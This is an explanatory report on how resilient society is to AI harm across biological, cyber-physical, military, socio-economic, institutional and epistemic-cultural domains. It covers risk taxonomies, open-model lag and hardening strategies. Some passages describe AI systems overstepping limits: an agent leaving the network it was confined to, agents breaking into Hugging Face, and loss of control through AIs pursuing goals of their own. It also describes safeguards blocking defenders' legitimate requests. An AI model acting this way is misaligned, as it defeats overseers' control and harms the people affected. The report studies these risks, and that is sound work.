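# Civilisational resilience to AI across six domains: biological, cyber-physical, military, socio-economic, institutional and epistemic-cultural

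## What civilisational resilience means and how the six domains are drawn

Civilisational resilience is the capacity of a society, or of many interdependent societies, to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going, recover and adapt. The word "resilience" has a long history in military planning, psychology and civil engineering. In AI policy, it shifts attention from the AI model to the world around it. It concerns what happens when companies and regulators fail to stop an AI system from doing harm, or when the system does what its makers wanted and harm follows anyway.

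Researchers disagree about how well societies would cope with AI. Some think society can harden itself in time by repairing software, watching for new diseases and keeping spare capacity. Others think AI will help attackers more than defenders, so protection will keep falling behind. A third group expects much of the damage to come without any attack, as people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI until they have no real say. Each view could be right about some parts of civilisation and wrong about others, which is a good reason to examine the parts separately.

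This report divides civilisational resilience to AI into six domains: biological, cyber-physical, military, socio-economic, institutional and epistemic-cultural. Each is a group of systems that civilisation depends on and through which AI could harm it. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, raised the underlying question in a talk for the Foresight Institute, where she proposed examining the "attack vectors" through which intelligent systems could make civilisation more fragile. The six domains are one possible answer to that question. They are a working division, not an established standard, and should be judged by how useful they are.

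### Hazards, exploits and their sources

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is the harmful event, exposure is whatever the event could reach, and vulnerability is how easily the exposed thing is harmed. Suppose criminals attack a scheduling program that many hospitals use. The attack is the hazard, the number of hospitals running the program is the exposure, and the lack of a rehearsed paper backup is a vulnerability. A hospital director can do little to prevent the attack but much more to make sure a backup is ready.

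Researchers define these terms differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and generally treats the model's dangerous capability as the hazard. The release of a pathogen is then the event, and the deaths are the consequence. This usage suits AI developers, who can test a capability and withhold it, better than it suits a water utility, which has to take the world's AI capabilities as given. The narrower definition, in which the hazard is the event itself, keeps the focus on society's side of the problem.

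An exploit is an action or process that turns a weakness in a domain into harm. In computer security, the word implies an attacker. It needs a broader meaning here because harm from AI can start in three different ways.

The familiar threat is human misuse, in which a person uses AI to do deliberate damage. An AI system can also act outside its instructions. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human input, might be told to stay inside one company's network but leave it because the task is easier to finish from elsewhere. Competitive pressure can also cause harm without anyone directing it. If one air force shortens the time its officers take to review a machine's targeting advice, a rival has a reason to do the same, and after a few rounds the review is a formality, even though no officer wanted that.

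In the research literature, AI systems and human decisions appear about equally often as causes of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted those with enough detail by cause. AI systems were the cause in 42% of the risks and human decisions in 38%. Another 21% arose between people and AI systems or had a cause that the original framework left unclear. Intended and unintended outcomes accounted for 35% each. These percentages are shares of the risks described in the literature and do not measure how often such harms happen.

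That last fifth deserves more attention than it gets. Slattery and colleagues observe that earlier frameworks rarely worked out the interactions in detail, and real incidents could easily involve several sources at once. For example, a firm under pressure from rivals might release an agent after too little testing, the agent might open a connection it shouldn't, and a criminal might find it. Checking customers' identities would help against the criminal but would not prevent the hurried release.

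### Resilience as lost service

Linkov, Trump and Hynes (2019), in *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), use the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of resilience. A resilient system can prepare for a bad event, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. They contrast this with ordinary risk management, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of each threat and strengthens the components most at risk. Resilience planning assumes that something will get through, perhaps a threat no one has listed.

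"Adaptation" has a second sense in writing on AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) uses it for changes in society that reduce the harm from AI capabilities without changing the capabilities or their spread. Such changes can come before a shock as well as after one.

Engineers put a number on absorption and recovery by tracking a system's output over time. Let Q(t) be the output on day t as a fraction of normal, and let T be the day on which output is back to normal. The lost service is the area between normal output and actual output:

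L = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − Q(t)) dt

If a water utility's output drops immediately to 40% of normal and then recovers in a straight line over ten days, its output after t days, as a fraction of normal, is Q(t) = 0.4 + 0.06t. The shortfall shrinks steadily from 60% to zero, averaging 30%, so the total loss over the ten days equals 3 days of normal service. On a graph, this loss is the area of a triangle ten days long and 0.6 high.

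A system can be resilient by absorbing a shock well or by recovering from it quickly. The loss halves to 1.5 days if better equipment keeps output from falling below 70%, or if better repair crews finish in five days instead of ten. With both improvements, it falls to 0.75 days. Linkov and colleagues describe a system that absorbs shocks well but recovers badly as "hard but brittle".

The total service lost has to be read together with the depth of the fall. A 10% shortfall lasting thirty days also adds up to 3 lost days of service, but a month of weak water pressure is a nuisance, whereas losing 60% of supply overnight can close hospitals. The total also leaves out irreversible harm, such as deaths during the disruption. A good record of handling ordinary shocks can also hide growing vulnerability to a large one. Linkov and colleagues give the example of investment markets, where traders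 adapt to each shock and take on riskier positions.

The deeper difficulty is finding something to count, so the measure fits power and water far better than law or public trust. Electricity can be measured in megawatt-hours. A court's work could be measured in cases decided, but that count would show no lost service if the court cleared its usual caseload but decided cases as a ruler ordered.

### The six domains

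The table gives each domain's function, some kinds of exploit and how long harm usually takes to unfold. The time scales are rough judgements, accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

| Domain | Function | Kinds of exploit | Usual time scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Keeps people, crops and livestock alive and healthy | A deliberately released pathogen that outruns detection and medical supplies; disease in genetically uniform crops | Weeks to years |
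| Cyber-physical | Runs software and the machinery it controls, including power, water and transport | Attacks on widely shared software that operators cannot repair in time; interference with industrial controls; one faulty component failing everywhere at once | Minutes to weeks |
| Military | Deters and limits organised violence | False or misread warnings in a crisis; autonomous weapons acting faster than commanders can intervene; cheap weapons in the hands of small groups | Minutes to days for escalation, years for an arms race |
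| Socio-economic | Produces and distributes goods, income and credit | Panics in banks and markets; job losses faster than people can retrain; dependence on a few suppliers | Hours to days in finance, years in employment |
| Institutional | Makes and enforces rules, and holds the powerful to account | Seizure of power without the usual need for human cooperation; agencies and courts swamped by machine-written filings; gradual handover of official decisions | Days for a seizure of power, years for a slow handover |
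| Epistemic-cultural | Lets people establish shared facts and pass on skills, values and ways of life | Mass-produced fakes and impersonation; persuasion tailored to each person; loss of skill and judgement through reliance on AI | Hours for a single falsehood, years to decades for lost trust |

Most rows below the cyber-physical one include both fast and slow harms. In the socio-economic domain, for example, a bank can fail in a weekend, while a trade disappears over the length of a working life. This matters for the dispute over hardening because emergency plans and spare parts are remedies for fast harm, whereas slow harm can erode things like public trust that can't be stockpiled.

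Other authors have divided society in similar ways for other purposes. The *Multidimensional Cybersecurity Framework for Strategic Foresight* (2022) also has six domains: physical, cultural, economic, social, political and cyber. It deals with the cyber strategy of a nation or a mission, so it has no separate domain for disease, and land, sea, air and space all fall under "physical". Linkov and colleagues use four domains that are layers of every system: physical, information, cognitive and social. A hospital, for example, has buildings, records, beliefs about what is going on, and staff who must work together, and a failure in any of these can stop treatment.

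The six domains overlap. Assigning a case to the domain where a function first fails, whatever route the cause took, settles most ambiguous cases. Later failures in other domains then count as stress spreading between domains.

A ransomware attack on a hospital, in which criminals lock the computers and demand payment, starts in the cyber-physical domain because records and scheduling fail first. It reaches the biological domain when delayed treatment harms patients. If an engineered virus filled the same hospital beyond capacity, a better firewall would not help, because the case would be biological from the start.

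The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined oil products in the United States, stayed within the cyber-physical domain. The ransomware hit accounting and billing, and the flow of fuel to the East Coast suffered (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Office software and fuel transport both belong to that domain.

An AI-assisted coup belongs to the institutional domain, even if it involves drones, soldiers and stolen passwords, because the first function to fail is control over who may rule and on what terms. Fighting between two halves of the army would also involve the military domain.

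The bank run started by a fake video is the hardest of these cases to classify. It is socio-economic because the bank fails first, as depositors withdraw their money. The video acts through people's beliefs, which suggests the epistemic-cultural domain, but one convincing fake does not stop a society from finding out what is true, and the bank may have disproved it by the afternoon. If depositors afterwards stop believing genuine announcements, that is a separate, slower loss in the epistemic-cultural domain.

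Sorting threats by the domain in which they start is useful because threats with similar outcomes can need different defences. In April 2021 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, worried that a cyberattack could leave financial institutions unable to track payments and so set off a market collapse, according to Small Wars Journal. Spare copies of the payment records would be a defence against that threat, which starts in the cyber-physical domain, but they would not calm depositors who had just watched a fake video of their bank's chief executive.

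The rule breaks down for slow harm. Suppose readers turn to AI summaries, local newspapers lose income and close, and residents stop sharing a common account of events. An economic function and an epistemic one decline together over years, and saying which failed first is somewhat arbitrary.

### Other ways of dividing the risk

Defining the domains by what suffers the damage is one choice among many. Chin reviewed about a dozen earlier overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their categories "fairly subjective". That seems right, since much depends on what each author wanted the list for.

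*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, divides security into three domains: digital, physical and political. The scheme is easy to remember, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) still used it to present experts' views on threats from generative AI. Defenders who use it have to think about an adversary and his target. But because it covers only malicious use, it leaves out accidents, competitive pressure and most of what might go wrong in the labour market. It also groups disease with other physical threats instead of giving it a separate domain.

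Avin was also the lead author of a 2018 paper on global catastrophic risks in general, whose classification is closer to resilience planning. Avin and his co-authors describe a catastrophe by the critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads across the world, and the failure of people or institutions to prevent or contain it. The classification is useful because it includes spread and failed prevention, which a list of six domains omits. It is less useful for slow disempowerment, where every critical system may keep working while people lose their influence over it.

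Slattery and colleagues built the largest of these schemes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their repository has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socio-economic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. It is very useful for finding gaps in coverage. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks covered risks from interactions between AI systems, which seems low given that AI agents are becoming more common.

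The repository is harder to use as a guide to what might break, because its categories are of different kinds. "Malicious actors" is a cause, "socio-economic harm" is an effect, and "lack of robustness" is a property of a machine. One subdomain groups cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, which the six-domain scheme places in three domains with quite different defences. Slattery and colleagues also say they could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact. In a companion study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated harm in ten areas on a five-point scale, which partly fills the gap on severity.

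*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) starts from the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of a general-purpose model's effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where those effects can spread at scale. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 of the 1,781 documents their search found, and from these identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

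This list is strong on things that societies value and can lose even while physical systems keep working. However, it puts biological weapons under warfare and has no category for the power grid. Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks tend to build up over time and seldom come from a single source. This offers only modest support for the gradual view of the danger, because they described what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible.

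The six domains also have gaps compared with these schemes. They leave out environmental damage, discrimination and animal welfare. They also have no category for loss of control over AI, which Uuk and colleagues list as a category and Chin counts twice, as a sudden event and as a gradual process. The six-domain scheme treats an AI system out of control as a source of exploits that has to do its harm through at least one of the domains. Anyone who fears such a system must therefore say what it would damage, but a system that gathers influence without damaging anything is easy to overlook.

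Sorting by damage also hides common causes. An AI system that finds software flaws quickly could affect hospitals, missile warning, banks and vote counting, but the table would show four unrelated entries. Chin avoids this by describing each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it develops linearly or through feedback. However, he classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together as linear, with effects mostly confined to those directly involved. This description fits contagious diseases poorly, since they can spread beyond the people first infected.

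The defences also have common causes. Measures taken in one domain affect the others, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so separate plans for the six domains would not make an adequate plan for the whole.

### Disruption, collapse, extinction and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk often use "catastrophe" for very different outcomes. The MIT study's threshold for "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One very bad hurricane can cost that much, and no one thinks it threatens civilisation. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

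Severe disruption is harm on a huge scale from which societies recover. Linkov and colleagues report that the Black Death killed up to 60% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. It transformed economic and social life, but European civilisation survived. By this standard, nearly every disaster in recorded history counts as disruption.

Collapse is harder to define. Linkov and colleagues define it as a permanent breakdown in the complexity of a state's social and economic network. It can begin when the network's centres fail or when the links between them fail, as when trade routes disappear but the cities they connected still stand. It can take a day or a generation, and poor households may not notice for some time. Simpler societies then form from what remains. Civilisations have collapsed in this sense many times, and people have built others.

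*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a much higher bar, irreversible civilisational collapse, in which humans may still be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. It is much harder to bring about than collapse because people live in scattered places under very different conditions, and whatever destroys one population has to reach the others too.

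Permanent disempowerment is the permanent loss of people's meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, with no realistic means of regaining it. The idea has precedents in philosophy. Bales (2025) cites Toby Ord, who counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a version that requires no tyrant and in which people may remain numerous and well off.

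These distinctions determine how much an argument has to prove. To end in extinction or irreversible collapse, an AI-mediated failure must have serious effects, then spread, then defeat attempts to stop it, and then outlast every effort at recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI system can break into a power company supports the early steps, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people could restore the grid in a week or a year, and the ability to recover is what separates disruption from collapse.

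Disempowerment, by contrast, involves no blackout and perhaps no shortages, so a measure of lost service could stay at zero throughout. Delegating decisions to AI does not prove disempowerment either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Assessing disempowerment therefore means checking whether those powers still work in practice. For example, a ministry that has handed its benefit decisions to an AI system may or may not be able to take them back next month, and may or may not still employ anyone who knows how to make them.

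## The case for hardening society

The case for hardening society starts from the prediction that cheaper AI systems outside anyone's control will before long do what only the most advanced systems can do this year. If so, a government that keeps dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands is only delaying their spread, and has to use that time to harden society against them.

Falling costs are the main reason to believe the prediction. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 at least 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A regulator can watch a few large laboratories, but the group of developers able to reach any fixed level of capability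 keeps growing, and might one day include private individuals.

Safeguards inside AI models help, but some developers release models without them, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can often remove them cheaply. They also get in the way of legitimate work. A model that refuses to discuss virology hinders medical students as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt too, but they don't propose dropping the safeguards.

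### From a new capability to its damage

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a causal chain with five steps:

1. Development: someone builds a system with a new capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could do harm, deliberately or by accident.
4. Initial harm: a harmful event follows, such as a break-in.
5. Impact: the event costs lives, money or security.

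Efforts to manage advanced AI have concentrated on its development and diffusion. Adaptation takes both as given and aims to reduce the harm that follows. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one person. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write hundreds of these messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

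Avoidance begins before an attacker writes anything. A company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make prosecution likely enough to discourage the attack. Punishment comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of it deters attackers.

The company can defend itself against the messages that arrive by training its staff to recognise them and installing software that flags them. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. That last measure is probably the sturdiest, since it still works after someone has been fooled.

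Remedies apply after the files have been stolen. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which design to build. Governments can also discourage the company's engineers from working for the foreign state, because stolen documents are often of limited use without people who know what they leave out.

The stages reinforce each other because expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. Halving each factor cuts the total to an eighth, so three mediocre measures can reduce damage more than one good one. AI could undo this gain. If it makes the messages so cheap that criminals send a hundred times as many, expected damage would still be more than twelve times its original level, not counting damage from weaknesses missing from the company's list.

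Remedies also vary widely in reliability. A country can correct a manipulated election by holding another, and Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections after various failures. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that when institutions hand their important decisions to AI, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. This works only if the agencies still have the authority and expertise to do so.

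### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time available for hardening society an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts from two opposing trends. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any level of performance already reached gets cheaper. Policies aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, while those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more and more people.

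Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes instead treating the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

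The lag between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, is a rough measure of the buffer. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

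Other measurements land nearby:

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyber capability of two leading open models | 4 to 7 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
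| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |

It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by that measure the gap has since widened a little. On cyber skills it has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but AISI and CAISI (2026) agree that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities like those of a closed model released in February. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

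The real buffer may be longer. Developers of open models may tune them harder to public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Most people also can't run the best open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) notes that Mozilla's configuration for one leading open model, Kimi K3, lists at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. These hardware requirements will slow down a lone amateur, but not a criminal group that can rent the chips.

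The buffer can also be shorter than the lag, or absent. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters, or uses prompts to get around its safeguards, doesn't have to wait for an open model. Defenders may also have to wait for access to a new model after its developer finishes it.

What fits into four months depends on how early the warning comes. Let *w* be the warning before a capability reaches the frontier, *b* the buffer, and *d* the time a defence takes to put in place. The defence is ready in time if

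d ≤ w + b

If a programme takes 18 months and the buffer is four months, the programme has to start 14 months before the capability exists. If developers and governments delay wide release by another six months, eight months of warning is enough. Toner recommends better forecasting and limited delays. She thinks the forecast for models that help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough in 2025.

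Some defences can plausibly be deployed within the buffer. A company that controls its own software can search it for flaws with a frontier model, fix them and send users the update within weeks. Email providers can adjust their filters, firms can require a second approval for large payments, and hospitals can practise working on paper.

Much of the rest of Toner's list cannot be done in four months. She suggests retraining the operators of critical infrastructure, developing a universal flu vaccine and building facilities that can scale up vaccine production quickly, all of which would take years. Stockpiling protective equipment is faster, since a government can place an order in a week, but it then has to wait for factories to fill the order. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), points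 out that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Governments can also use up the buffer while deciding what to do. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). At the time, Washington was still arguing about how to release two of Anthropic's models.

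So the four-month figure supports hardening as a permanent programme much better than as a reaction to each new model. Toner does not promise that hardening will succeed. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil, and she does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

### Resilience without extraordinary powers

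Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy but start from different assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and regard a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own goals as speculative. They worry more about what people will do with AI, and about governments taking on sweeping powers to stop those people.

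Their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026) defines an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on undemonstrated harms, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Nuclear weapons controls were also burdensome, but inspectors could track enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to expand from chip exports to open models, and then to licences for each release. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make all these controls ineffective. Resilience spreads defences across society, so no single failure disables them all.

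Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with fifteen-year-olds taking down large shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

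An episode from July 2026 supports their worry about restrictions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The company defended itself with GLM-5.2 instead. This single case shows that defenders need access to capable models, not that everyone does. A scheme that gave vetted defenders access to unrestricted closed models would have met the same need.

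Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest in its reliance on government. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the US federal government is bad at all three. They take this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the repairs will be finished in time. A critic could accept their whole account of Washington and fairly conclude that a crude restriction is the only measure the government can manage.

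Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that some resilience policies carry risks. Early-warning systems and whistleblower protections should help however AI develops. Encouraging open models and competition helps if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The two would proceed cautiously and be ready to reverse course, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

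### Choosing which technologies to speed up

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. He is enthusiastic about technology but selective about which kinds to build, and wants to speed up those that protect people without giving anyone a new means of attack. Cleaner indoor air is a good example, since it slows the spread of disease and is hard to turn into a weapon.

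In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reviews the idea's first year and lists biological, physical, cyber and information defence among its branches. He points to progress on open-source vaccines and on Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts. Both projects are promising, but their progress is not yet evidence that they reduce harm.

In addition to defence, Buterin proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide mechanism in industrial computing hardware that could impose a "soft pause", according to Coinlive's summary of his review. This is a substantial concession to the other side. A pause would lengthen the buffer for every defence at once, but it would need the central coordination that a decentralised programme otherwise tries to avoid.

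Nora Ammann centres her argument on that tension. She fears two opposite failures. One actor, human or AI, could pull so far ahead that it imposes its will on everyone else. Or no actor dominates, but competition erodes whatever does not help actors compete, including safety and human control, until humanity can no longer steer its future.

Concentrating AI in a few hands limits reckless competition but makes domination more likely, and spreading it widely does the reverse. To avoid both, Ammann proposes a broad coalition of people and AI systems that can make agreements, check that members keep them, and jointly fund protections that no member would fund alone, such as disease monitoring and software with mathematical proofs of its security. Even a strong actor has reason to cooperate if it would lose more by attacking the coalition than by joining it.

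In her talk for the Foresight Institute, Ammann described resilience as necessary for continued progress as well as for safety. Her argument goes further than the others because it addresses the slow loss of control as well as attacks. It also assumes more, namely that AI progress will be gradual enough for several powers to remain in contention and that defence will be reasonably cheap compared with attack. She thinks defence probably is that cheap, but she calls this an empirical question and accepts that there may be little anyone can do if attack has the advantage.

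### The comparison with road safety

Supporters of adaptation cite cars as an example of society getting better at living with a technology. In Britain and elsewhere, road deaths rose with traffic for much of the twentieth century, then fell from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars did not get slower. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a member of Bernardi's group, credits the fall to seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

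Road safety shows that harm need not grow in step with a technology's use. But seatbelts and crumple zones are changes to the car. In the terms Bernardi and colleagues use for AI, they look more like safeguards built into the product than adaptation around it. The record on roads therefore favours working on both, and offers little support for hardening society while leaving AI developers alone.

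The time scale is a more serious problem. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. Society had decades to repeat this cycle with cars, and it took decades to act on smoking even after the danger was widely understood. Mozilla estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that the length of task closed AI models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly tenfold during an 18-month programme, and the defence would have to work against a very different technology from the one its designers had studied.

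Road accidents also have no adversary who adapts to the defences, whereas a fraudster will test his messages against a new filter until one gets through. And because road deaths come in thousands of separate crashes, engineers could learn from each year's losses and do better the next. Online fraud also comes in many separate incidents, which makes it a good candidate for hardening by trial and error. Defences against an engineered pandemic would instead have to be paid for and built based on a forecast, because the first one could kill millions before anyone had learned from it.

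## The case that defence cannot keep up

Defences that usually work may not be good enough against a threat like an engineered pandemic. That worry leads some writers to reject hardening as the main strategy. Some expect destructive technology to become so easy to use that someone will use it. Others expect people to build an AI so much more capable than they are that none of their defences will hold against it. Both groups conclude that governments must keep people from building or obtaining the dangerous technology.

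### Inventions nobody can take back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing one, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

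Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would be enough to make one. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery. Closing physics departments would make students wonder what the government was hiding. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs.

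The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Societies might recover from that, so devastation is not necessarily collapse or extinction.

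Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would choose to use it | A physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet |
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
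| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Experts have made the kind of mistake that Type 0 involves. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. Twelve years earlier, their colleagues had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not.

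A type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small atomic bomb. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

He also explains why ordinary precautions would help less than expected. Deterrence does nothing against people who don't mind dying, and access controls fail if the ingredients are everywhere. He estimates that even halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder would cut the type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. As a rough calculation, suppose causing devastation could take anywhere from one attacker to a thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of those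 three steps, or 10% of the range.

That leaves policing and world governance on a scale that no society has tried. Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that it could entrench a tyranny, but argues that a government could not build it after a warning, because it might have only days or hours to act. For a type 1 technology, the adaptation buffer would then be close to zero.

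These are the sweeping powers that Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid, and adopting them would mean a large sacrifice to guard against a vulnerability that may not exist. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. The hypothesis gives no date for a catastrophe, so another year without one is only slight evidence against it.

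### An adversary that searches

Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as a possible real case of type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think nobody would win such a race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and MIRI has added a draft treaty to the book's online resources.

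Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with ours. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They expect humanity to lose the resulting conflict, a contest that "wouldn't even be close", according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of the book. If they are right, defences such as better firewalls and vaccine factories would change how people lose but give them little chance of winning.

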